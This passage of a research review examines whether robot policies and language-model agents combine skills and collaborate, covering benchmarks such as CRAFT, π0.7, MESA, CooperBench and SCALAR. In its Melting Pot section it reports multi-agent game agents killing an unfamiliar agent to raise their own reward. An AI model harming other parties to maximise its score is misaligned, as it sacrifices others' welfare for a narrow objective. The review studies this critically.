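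The three-skill test adds a button to press at the end and uses only red and blue. The researchers demonstrated the all-red and all-blue sequences and tested the other six. Most of GR00T's successes were in the two sequences where the plate and button were the same color and the cube was the other. It seems to have unlearned the link between cube and plate but kept the one between plate and button.

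These scores are somewhat inflated. For every method, the researchers saved several copies of each model during training and reported the one that did best on the new combinations, using the same test runs to choose and score it. Under CRAFT, the model also practised reading invented instructions for combinations that nobody had demonstrated. With four cubes and four plates, those are exactly the 12 combinations in the test, so they were less thoroughly held out than under ordinary fine-tuning.

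That hardly matters to a developer, since writing an instruction takes almost no effort and a demonstration takes a person's time. It matters more for the 2021 argument, because CRAFT succeeded by giving the model a kind of practice with the new combinations, so it doesn't show that practice with some combinations prepares a policy for others. The method also assumes that every chore follows the same order of operations, such as pick, place and press.

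### New chores for π0.7

For π0.7, Physical Intelligence instead made the training data as broad as it could. The data include recordings of many kinds of robot doing many kinds of chore in laboratories and homes, as well as videos of people, material from the web and earlier models' attempts, some of them failures. The recordings have detailed labels, which can include an instruction for the current step, ratings of speed and quality, and a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. When the robot is working, a separate image model can generate that picture.

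Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 without fine-tuning it for particular tasks. In one test, as with the coloured cubes, the instruction conflicted with a habit in the training data. Robots clearing a table in that data always put rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in a dish bin. When asked to do the reverse, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. It also moved food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data only showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave, but it depended on the generated pictures to do this.

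π0.7 could also do some new short tasks on request. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped a pair of headphones, though the company had not set out to collect data for any of these.

Longer chores needed a person's help. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when someone talked it through the chore with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The developers then used records of this coaching to train a second model to issue the instructions. On five new chores, the two models together did about as well as the robot with a live coach, and nobody had to steer the arm. By then, though, people had already supplied a plan for each chore several times.

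A coached robot still has to carry out each step from wherever the last one left it, so one skill affects the next. But the coach decides which skill to use and when, which is much of what combining skills involves.

Ai and colleagues put success on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, at 60 to 80%, compared with over 90% for many seen tasks. They acknowledge that it is hard to know what "unseen" means with so much data. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in DROID, a public collection of robot data. The data may also contain relevant behaviour under another label or as an incidental part of another chore. Ai and colleagues reply that remixing familiar behaviour is the essence of compositional generalisation. That seems right, but testing it still requires showing that the combination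 is new, and nobody can be sure of that for the air fryer.

The shirt-folding experiment is easier to check, because a company knows which robots it has used for which chores. It had collected folding data on a pair of small, light arms and data on other chores on a pair of large industrial ones. π0.7 then succeeded in 80% of its attempts to fold shirts with the large arms. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs. The model also changed its grip, reaching straight down for the cloth, whereas people steering the smaller arms had often tilted the gripper. This is impressive transfer, though it combines a skill with a new body rather than with another skill.

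To test whether variety matters, Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most diverse data did much worse at new short tasks. *SIMA 2* lacked such a comparison. The result is good evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show why. The most diverse data are also the most likely to contain something close to a test task, so the model may have lost some near matches as well as a general ability to recombine skills.

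### Pairings that vary

π0.7's success and the failures with the cubes could have many causes, since the models, data and tasks all differ. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, help to narrow them down. Their benchmark did not include π0.7, so it offers no independent check on the company's results, but it did include π0.5, the best of the fully fine-tuned models in the cube test. They fine-tuned it on 70 simulated chores with 100 demonstrations each. Every demonstration takes place in a new scene, with several objects and several places where they could go, so the picture doesn't reveal the task. When they replaced the instructions with random ones, π0.5's success rate fell sharply.

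π0.5 scored 62.8% on the trained chores and 46.7% on 20 new combinations, a far smaller gap than in the cube test. The results for individual tasks show that even this gap comes from the longer chores. Twelve of the new combinations involve moving one object to a new destination, such as putting an apple on a plate, sometimes after opening a container. On these, π0.5 averaged about 65%, no worse than on the chores it had practised. On the other eight, which have more steps, it averaged about 19%.

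Varied pairings therefore seem to remove most of the difficulty seen with the cubes. When π0.5 completed any task in MESA's new combinations, it was the right one about 82% of the time. In the LIBERO test, where training had paired the cream cheese with one destination and the wine bottle with two, the figure was about 55%. The two tests count wrong tasks slightly differently, but the difference is large.

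The 200 cube demonstrations covered every skill with as little mixing as possible, whereas Arora and Goyal assume that skills are mixed at random. A world designed to require several faculties could have the same flaw. If every guarded pool in training had a weak guard, an agent could learn to fight whenever it was thirsty, and it would die at the first pool with a strong guard.

### The missing plan

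In MESA, π0.5 had a separate problem with longer chores. After training, it could put a fish in a pan 72% of the time and a head of garlic 78% of the time. If the two were independent, it would manage both about 56% of the time. When asked to put both in the pan, it failed all 50 attempts. Its success rates on three other two-object chores were 2 to 12%.

One explanation is that the trained chores end once the object is in place. The policy has then never practised going on to a second object. Chores made of overlapping pieces went better. Training included opening a drawer and putting something in, and also putting something in a drawer and closing it. π0.5 could do all three steps in a row 40 to 46% of the time, for two drawers, and did about as well with a box. (With a microwave, it managed only 2%.)

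This fits the air fryer result. A coach who gives a new instruction after each step turns a long chore into a series of short ones, which π0.7 does well. Without a coach, the policy has to choose each next step itself, and demonstrations of short chores don't teach that.

Wilcox and colleagues also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on a two-arm version of the benchmark. The model was not trained on the benchmark's demonstrations and moved the arms by specifying where each gripper should go. It succeeded at 34.7% of new combinations, close to π0.5's 37.5%, and did only slightly better on the ordinary chores (41.2%), where π0.5 scored 68.7%. A model that has never seen the demonstrations can't learn habits from them, which may also have helped the general-purpose agent in the EBench pilot. But GPT-6.1 Sol was much too slow to control the arms in real time.

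### How much breadth helps

MESA's evidence on breadth is mixed. Wilcox and colleagues compared π0 with a model of the same design that had no robot training before fine-tuning. Earlier robot training raised success on new single-arm combinations from 17.7% to 27.5%, but made almost no difference on two-arm combinations. The quality of the earlier training seems to matter a lot. On the single-arm chores, π0.5 given ten demonstrations of each chore consistently beat π0 given 100.

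Adding more chores during fine-tuning did not improve π0.5's score on new combinations. Wilcox and colleagues added ten demonstrations of each of 736 further chores while keeping the number of training steps the same, and the score went from 46.7% to 45.6%. The added chores used the same verbs as the original 70 with different objects, and the original data already had varied pairings. Removing the most diverse fifth of π0.7's data, however, probably removed whole kinds of behaviour, which may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the π0.7 diversity experiment.

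Breadth also has to survive fine-tuning. π0.5 had trained on a wide range of robot data before the KAIST researchers gave it their 200 demonstrations, and it still scored only 8.4% on the new combinations. When they allowed only small adjustments to the part of the network that handles images and text, it scored 46.3%. They raised this to 66.5% with a method that trains a second copy on pictures alone and exaggerates the difference that the instruction makes:

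movement = picture-only prediction + ω × (prediction with instruction − picture-only prediction)

Setting ω = 1 gives the ordinary policy, and ω = 5 gave the best result. So π0.5 had retained some ability to follow the whole instruction, but the instruction had too little influence on its movements. The same measures did little for π0 or GR00T, which stayed below 7%.

To measure how much of the problem comes from the pairings, researchers could spread the same 200 demonstrations over eight combinations, so that each cube goes to two plates and each plate receives two cubes, and then test the other eight. If ordinary fine-tuning then worked nearly as well as CRAFT, developers could avoid much of the problem by choosing more carefully which tasks to demonstrate.

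## Collaboration: whether teamwork follows from training agents alone

The robot policies in the cube test had practised every skill the new tasks required. An agent that trains alone gets no practice at collaboration, because it never has to divide up work, tell a partner what it knows or allow for what the partner will do. If such an agent still collaborated well, developers would have less reason to build collaboration into training worlds.

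### Single-agent and multi-agent test scores

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, argue that language models don't become good teammates just by getting better at working alone. They name four abilities that a model needs around others: understanding what others believe, want and feel; planning with their actions in mind; communicating precisely and briefly; and adapting when a partner does something unexpected. Their experiments cover the first two.

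The study covered 41 models from the Qwen and LLaMA families, released between 2023 and 2025, with 0.5 to 235 billion parameters. Each model took seven tests. Four were single-agent tests, two were about understanding other people, and the last, CoordinationQA, has 198 questions about four cooperative games. Between the first Qwen models and Qwen3, the average single-agent score of models with about 8 billion parameters rose from 23% to 64%. Their average score on understanding others rose only from 44% to 55%, and planning scores at this size stayed largely flat in both families.

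Hu and colleagues conclude that multi-agent intelligence won't appear as a by-product of single-agent training. They want developers to collect data on interactions, use rewards that depend on who the partner is, and train populations of different models together, since no single partner can represent everyone an agent might meet.

### Harder tests or a different kind of test

The multi-agent tests might simply be harder. The individual test scores, which Hu and colleagues list in an appendix, are less clear than the averages.

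| Test | Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 12% | 81% |
| Coding | 30% | 73% |
| Graduate-level science | 28% | 36% |
| Other people's beliefs and intentions | 45% | 65% |
| Understanding a cooperative game | 38% | 57% |
| Planning jointly in the same games | 14% | 19% |

Scores on the science test, which needs no teamwork, rose less than scores on questions about other people's beliefs, so slow progress isn't limited to multi-agent tests. Maths and coding may have improved so much because developers worked especially hard on them. Model size also made more difference than the paper's title suggests. Within Qwen3, the average CoordinationQA score rises from about 32% for the smallest model to 54% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

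Joint planning looks like a separate problem from understanding the games, but the study can't show how much of the difficulty comes from having a partner and how much from planning itself. Qwen3-32B answered 82% of the questions about understanding the games but only 34% of those about joint planning, and none of the 41 models scored above 36% on joint planning. Choosing a good move takes more than understanding the game, even for a player who controls both characters, and the study has no single-player version of the planning questions for comparison.

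Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) made this separation with small mazes in *The Collaboration Gap*. Each of 32 models tried to solve mazes alone with a complete map, then alone with two half-maps that together showed the whole maze, and then with a copy of itself, where each copy had one half-map and both had to agree on every move. Half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map. About a third did clearly worse with two half-maps, and virtually all did worse with a partner than alone.

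A lone solver given both half-maps had the same mazes and the same total information as a pair, so harder mazes can't explain the drop. Pairs often failed over matters that a lone solver never has to settle, such as how to write coordinates. In one conversation, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. OpenAI's o3, which did much better than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, began by defining its coordinates and asking for the information it lacked. When a stronger model wrote the opening messages and a weaker one took over, much of the gap disappeared. The weaker models could apparently work with a partner once the stronger model had established a common language, but they were bad at establishing one themselves.

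This is good evidence that collaboration requires a different kind of ability. But agents may not need multi-agent training to learn it, since o3 may have learned to define its terms from writing clear explanations for people.

### Unfamiliar partners in the Melting Pot contest

Game-playing agents have a related problem, because a group that trains together can develop habits that work only within the group. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that tested for this. Entrants trained a population of agents for each of four games, and the organisers mixed those agents with others they had not trained with. Sometimes a few of an entrant's agents joined a large group of unfamiliar ones, and sometimes a few unfamiliar agents joined a large group of the entrant's. The games set individual gain against the good of the group. In one, at least one agent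 has to spend time cleaning up instead of collecting rewards.

Entrants could practise on 22 public line-ups, but the final ranking used 51 that they had not seen. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the strongest baseline. Instead of training agents, the winning team wrote separate rules by hand for each game, including rules for telling its own agents from strangers.

High-scoring agents often left the strangers badly off. In a game about territory, two agents from the same population killed the only stranger and shared the land. Entrants were ranked only by their own agents' rewards, so this raised their score, much as removing gifts helped the winners of the 2023 Neural MMO competition. The contest therefore tested whether agents could do well among strangers, which is only part of being a good teammate. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures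 of the group's welfare.

### Survival, crafting and cooperation in one game

Teams in Meta MMO learned to move together for defence, but a 2025 game makes its agents depend on one another much more. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, adapted Craftax, a single-player game of gathering, crafting and fighting on nine increasingly dangerous levels. Their cooperative version, Craftax-Coop, has three agents with different jobs:

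- The Forager alone can hunt, grow crops and collect water.
- The Miner alone can make pickaxes and torches, and place stone for shelter.
- The Warrior does double damage and alone can make the better swords.

An agent that needs something broadcasts a request, and a teammate at any distance has ten steps to hand it over. To make a stone sword, for example, the Warrior has to get stone from the Miner. Agents can also revive dead teammates. All three share the reward whenever one of them achieves something for the first time in an episode.

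Al Omari and colleagues trained agents with three standard algorithms for a billion steps each. The agents learned some useful trades, but most still died of thirst or hunger. A Forager that fails to pass on water harms its teammates only many steps later, so agents learning by trial and error have trouble connecting the mistake with its result. A small immediate reward for maintaining food and water supplies improved scores noticeably. Extra training helped much less. With one algorithm, MAPPO, four billion more steps added only 2% of the maximum reward, and agents reached the third level in fewer than 2% of episodes.

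Exploring and planning ahead are hard in Craftax even without teammates, so teamwork may not explain the agents' low scores. The best agent in the single-player game averaged only 18% of the maximum reward. MAPPO's agents traded the most but finished with the lowest score, so learning to trade didn't guarantee good play overall. A clearer test would be to train agents to play well alone, then give them the three jobs and measure how much team practice they still need. No agent yet plays the single-player game well enough for this.

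### The case that strong models already coordinate

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive recent result on the other side in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Without any further training, they gave language models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the rules of a cooperative game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The goal was to play well with programs written independently, but the models could test their programs only against themselves.

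In one layout of Overcooked V2, a game set in a shared kitchen, partners have to settle on a convention during play. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with copies of themselves scored 194 with their usual partners and −30 with agents from a separate training run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with themselves and 218 with programs from separate runs. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. In the card game Yokai, the best programs averaged 6.9 points in a setting where human pairs had averaged 5.7, though over only 25 games.

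More capable models generally wrote better cooperative programs, which suggests that teamwork improves as models do. Memory of the games probably isn't the main explanation, because GPT-6 Astra's programs beat every earlier method on all six standard kitchen layouts even though it could not name any of them.

Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on similar text might simply choose similar conventions. Results in the card game Hanabi reduce this worry, because one of the partners was a program that the Hanabi community wrote to follow human players' conventions. Fable's programs scored 14.9 out of 25 with it, compared with at most 5.6 for earlier methods. When Fable received the conventions in writing, their score rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the community's program scores when paired with itself.

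So strong models can reason very well about how to cooperate. But in these experiments they did this before the game, with time to test and revise, and a fixed program then played it. It's also unclear whether the models' developers had already trained them to work in teams, so the result can't show that single-agent training was enough.

### Two agents on the same code

Agents do much worse when they have to cooperate while they work than when they work alone. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate features to add to the same software. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Exchanging messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't significantly raise their success rate. On a small set of tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30%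 with four.

A newer model has the same difficulty. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs of requests. Some pairs clash because both agents rewrite the same line. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants it in descending order. Other pairs require the two agents' code to fit together. In every pair, a single solution can satisfy both requests.

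| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with both requests given to each agent | 56% | 83% |
| Two agents taking one turn each | 54% | 77% |

In 58% of the cases where parallel agents failed on clashing requests, each agent's code passed its own tests but no way of merging the two worked. Coding skill was therefore not enough to produce a joint result. Human pairs might also struggle if they could not see each other's work, so some of the difficulty comes from the setup.

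The fifth row is the most informative. When the researchers gave each agent the other's full request, which agents with a message channel could have shared themselves, success on clashing requests rose from 20% to 56%. These agents were also told to solve both problems, so one of them may sometimes have done both jobs. Even good communication wasn't always enough, because in some runs the agents agreed on a correct design but each left the merging to the other.

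### Learned teamwork and imposed organisation

Taking turns recovered most of the lost performance without any training. *Relic* (2026) reports a similar effect from organising two agents as equal partners, each responsible for one feature. With Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent completed 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks, an ordinary pair completed 13 and the organised pair completed 28. Organisation can also work at a much larger scale. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that fluid motion can break down in finite time, and Chirra and colleagues say about 10,000 agents worked on the problem. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the coordination OpenAI designed and how much the agents worked out themselves.

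The difference matters when agents belong to different people, because nobody can then assign all the roles or make every agent wait its turn. It may not matter much to a developer who controls all the agents.

There is some evidence that training can improve teamwork directly. *CoRe-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a planner that writes plans for other coding agents, and a measure of how much the collaboration helped rose steadily for three different base models. But the planner may have learned what suits those particular teammates. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network through play with copies of itself and also rewarded it for matching the moves of GPT-6 Astra's program. The network scored 21.8 when playing with bots trained on human games, against 17.9 for the program alone. Practice clearly helped, though part of the gain may have come from a better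 memory for earlier moves, which is useful to any player.

Researchers could test for learned teamwork by training two copies of a model, one on tasks with varied partners and the other on similar tasks alone, until both were equally good at working alone. They would then pair each copy with unfamiliar partners on new kinds of task, without assigning roles, turns or a leader. If the copy trained with partners did better, it would have learned something about teamwork that solo training had not taught. Repeating the test with a well-chosen way of organising the team would show whether good organisation makes training with partners unnecessary.

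*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) provides a suitable task, an eight-step invoice calculation split among copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten. Every failure concerned whether to round the figures at each step or once at the end. The instructions settled this, but the question fell between two agents' steps and neither agent was responsible for it. The teams discussed rounding in every run and never agreed. In the study's other tasks, telling one agent that it was the coordinator did not reliably help, so an imposed solution would probably have to make a particular agent responsible for the rounding rule. Agents that had learned teamwork should notice that nobody was responsible and settle the question themselves.

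## Combining skills outside the network

A developer who controls a team of agents can organise it from outside instead of training the agents to cooperate. The same approach can work for the skills of a single agent. The developer trains each skill separately, and a planner chooses which one to use next. A surrounding program, or harness, runs the chosen skill, checks the result and returns control to the planner. No single network has to learn to combine the skills. For example, a person acted as the planner by talking π0.7 through loading an air fryer.

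The 2021 argument depends on the assumption that no method is easier than multi-faculty training for making an agent combine its skills. The most obvious candidate for an easier method is a harness. Its main attraction is that nobody has to train the agent on each combination. Twenty skills can form 8,000 sequences of three, but the agent needs only twenty rounds of training if every skill works from wherever the previous one stopped.

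### Chaining skills in Craftax

Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, tried this in Craftax, the game of gathering, crafting and fighting that Al Omari and colleagues adapted for teams, and in Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with one level. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5, reads about the game and proposes skills, each with preconditions and effects. To make an iron pickaxe, for example, the agent needs a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe, wood, coal and iron. Afterwards it has the pickaxe and has used up some of the materials.
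2. A symbolic planner, which is a search program that works only with these lists, finds an order in which earlier skills supply what later ones need.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy for the first skill in the plan that the agent lacks. The agent uses its earlier skills to reach the starting point, or restarts from a saved game there, and then practises the new skill.
4. Once the agent has succeeded a few times, GPT-5 compares those attempts with its lists and corrects them.

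With the corrections, the agent collected a diamond 88% of the time, compared with 67% without them. GPT-5's first estimate was that the agent needed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before going for a diamond, but 9, 5 and 1 were enough.

| Goal | SCALAR | Best ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a diamond (Classic) | 88.2% | 46.9% |
| Keep a plant until it ripens and eat it (Classic) | 91.7% | 55.3% |
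| Enter the dungeon | 58.4% | 96.5% |
| Kill eight orcs to open the way to the mines | 35.0% | 1.9% |
| Enter the mines | 9.1% | 0% |

Every agent trained for a billion steps, but the ordinary agents earned reward for all the game's achievements, while SCALAR's agents trained only towards the goal. Some of SCALAR's lead may come from this narrower objective.

The dungeon result shows a drawback of that focus. The ordinary agents learned to fight zombies and skeletons on the surface, which later helped them survive underground. SCALAR's agents skipped those fights because an agent can enter the dungeon without them. A list of preconditions leaves out abilities that are useful but not necessary, and agents can learn these in a broad training world.

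SCALAR also trains its skills together. While the agent practises a new skill, training keeps updating the earlier ones, and an earlier skill gets credit for rewards that come later in the chain. This taught the agent not to rush towards iron ore if it would end up badly hurt next to a monster, even though the planner would count that as success. The skills had therefore practised together in the chains that Zabounidis and colleagues used to test them. The planner made learning much easier, but the experiment doesn't show that skills practised only separately will work together.

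### Dividing a long task into familiar pieces

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a similar idea with text. Its main harness, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes a program that cuts the document into pieces, sends them to fresh copies of the model and combines the answers. For example, the main model can count the questions about places in a list of many thousands without reading the whole list. Each copy only has to label a few questions, which it can already do, so an unfamiliar task can be split into familiar ones.

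They trained a 30-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Training covered only the main model's decisions about how to divide the work. With the harness, scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Without it, the model often did very well on the short versions but improved much less on the long ones. The harness also helped most when the test changed the subject instead of the length. In one such test, the model trained on finding opinions in Twitter posts and was then tested on finding errors in transcripts from language models.

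These results are impressive, but they are closer to transfer than to skill composition. Handling a longer document mostly means repeating the same step, and handling a new subject means applying the same plan to different content, so neither requires the model to combine skills in a new way.

A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer. It used another of their models, RLM-27B, which they had trained on synthetic examples of how to divide up particular kinds of task. They took 87 tasks that the model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in groups of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If success on each task were independent, the model would finish about 90% of the groups (0.975⁴). It finished 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. Telling it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole harness lowered the completion rate to 47.2%, while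 training it on examples of doing so raised the rate to 77.5%.

So this model, at least, still needed to practise combining skills even with the harness. The same extra training didn't help the original model, which had not learned to solve the individual tasks reliably. In the Countdown experiment, too, practice at combining skills helped only a model that already had the component skills. However, the four tasks were only loosely connected, because one answer unlocked the next task but did not change how to solve it.

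### New combinations for robots

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* reports a bookmark-and-pen pilot in which a general-purpose agent succeeded in all ten trials and two trained policies succeeded in none. This result looks like strong support for combining skills outside the network. The agent was GPT-6 Astra in a harness that gave it camera pictures and let it choose where to move the robot's grippers. The trained policies either stopped after placing the bookmark or reached for the pen out of order.

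Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, even with only ten trials each. But all the trials used the same instruction, and putting a pen on a book was new to the policies. GPT-6 Astra also planned the task and chose the movements itself, without calling any separately trained skills, so the pilot mainly shows how well a general-purpose model can follow a new instruction.

In *Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of the approach, in simulation. They cut demonstrations of whole tasks into skills, trained several policies for each skill, then froze the policies. A language-model agent had to combine them in 16 new cases that skipped a step, changed the order or started with part of the work already done. The agent solved eight cases when it had descriptions of how each policy worked and where it should apply, and two without them.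 A fixed rule that followed the demonstrated order solved one.

In one case, the robot had to return a full container without pouring it out. The notes for the returning skill described an empty container, but they also included the fact that the policy ignored the contents. The agent correctly inferred that a full container would make no difference. This combination was held out, and no policy had to be retrained for it. Sixteen cases are too few for a precise success rate, but they show that a planner can find new uses for a skill if it has information about what the skill depends on.

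### Errors at the handover

The strongest practical objection is that one skill can succeed and still leave the next one unable to start. Suppose a robot has to pick up a can. The navigation skill brings the can into view and stops with it still out of reach, but the grasping skill was trained only on objects within reach.

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in simulated homes. Most skills succeeded 77 to 100% of the time when they started from clean positions taken from demonstrations. When a planner chained the same skills, the robot completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. If each step succeeded independently 85% of the time and a run ended at the first failure, a robot would complete about 40% of a twelve-step plan on average. These robots could also retry,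 so they should have done better than that. The two tests used different scoring and few trials, but handovers between skills probably explain much of the gap.

The bound from He, Li and colleagues describes the same difficulty in text problems. The KAIST researchers may have run into it when they gave π0.5 separate instructions for picking and placing.

Better checking of whether each skill has worked helps a robot combine skills. In *MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model plans, another checks camera pictures to see whether each skill has worked, and the planner can change the plan after a failure. The system succeeded in 65% of 40 trials on four household tasks, compared with 42.5% for a system with a separate model for each task. Without the checker, success fell to 10%. Another remedy is to restore the conditions that the next skill needs before starting it.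 The harness in *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) does this, which helped a robot open and close three drawers in turn.

Two methods prepare skills for handovers during training. Jiang and colleagues included the end of the previous skill and the beginning of the next in each skill's data, while SCALAR let later rewards shape earlier skills. Both methods therefore train skills to fit together to some extent, which supports part of the 2021 argument.

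### Skills used in turn and skills used at once

A planner can easily combine skills when each one finishes before the next begins. This is much harder when the agent must use them at the same time and each has to keep adjusting to the other. For example, a robot passing a cup from one hand to the other has to keep hold of it with the first hand until the second has a firm grip.

GPT-6 Astra failed 90% of attempts at an EBench task that includes such a pass. It couldn't see the result of each movement command until the movement ended, typically about a second and a half later. In one attempt, the supporting hand withdrew too early and the cup fell off the table. On three two-handed tabletop tasks, including this one, the agent averaged 31.7%, while the best trained policy averaged 91.7%. That policy had learned from demonstrations of the whole task, with both arms moving together. Its advantage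 could also come from more frequent feedback, so a faster planner might close some of the gap.

A planner that knows the distance, the remaining water and the odds can handle the guarded pool by comparing walking with fighting. But if the agent has to fight while backing towards the water, there is no point where one skill ends and the other begins. SCALAR has a milder form of this problem, because its agents look for the entrance to the mines only after killing eight orcs, although it would be quicker to look during the fighting.

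A developer could train fighting while retreating as a single skill. But then one network has to learn to use both abilities together, and the developer has to provide a training world that requires both. A harness can therefore reduce the number of combinations that need training, but some will still need it.

### Where the planner's ability came from

A symbolic planner needs no training. Planners like the one in SCALAR date back to 1971, and they can chain any skills whose preconditions and effects someone has described correctly. They are an exception to the claim that agents need training that demands several abilities at once, at least for skills used one after another in situations that lists of preconditions and effects can describe.

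In SCALAR, though, the descriptions came from GPT-5, which already had information about similar games. Its mistakes included listing three pieces of iron for an iron pickaxe, as in *Minecraft*, when Craftax requires one. It was broadly right about the order, from wood to tools to mining. SCALAR can correct wrong quantities. When the researchers changed the recipe to two pieces of iron, success at collecting a diamond fell to 5.4%, then recovered to 86.1% once GPT-5 had examined new attempts. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method where the model's basic account of which steps depend on which is wrong.

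When a language model does the planning itself, the result depends more on what it has already learned. In *DROM* (2026), a system for robot arms, the largest source of failure was the language model choosing a wrong sequence of skills, which happened in 16.8% of trials. Zhang and colleagues found that, before any training with it, the same harness lowered a weaker model's average score on eight hard text tasks from 22.6 to 15.3 but raised a stronger model's from 30.5 to 46.1. The stronger model must have already had some ability to divide up work, which the weaker one lacked.

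That ability could have come from pretraining on a broad range of text. The EBench researchers attribute GPT-6 Astra's knowledge of tasks to its pretraining on images and text, but they did not test this. If they are right, the planner learned from a corpus what Suarez and colleagues wanted agents to learn from training worlds, and the 2021 question now applies to the planner rather than the policy. The ability could also have come from later reinforcement learning on agent tasks, many of which require several abilities at once. In that case, the planner had the kind of training that Suarez and colleagues argued for in 2021.

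Researchers could separate these explanations by testing one language model as the planner in an unfamiliar game, both before and after its training on agent tasks. The game's rules should contradict common sense so that neither version can rely on remembered recipes, and both versions should have the same set of trained skills. If the earlier version planned almost as well, broad pretraining would probably be enough for the planner.
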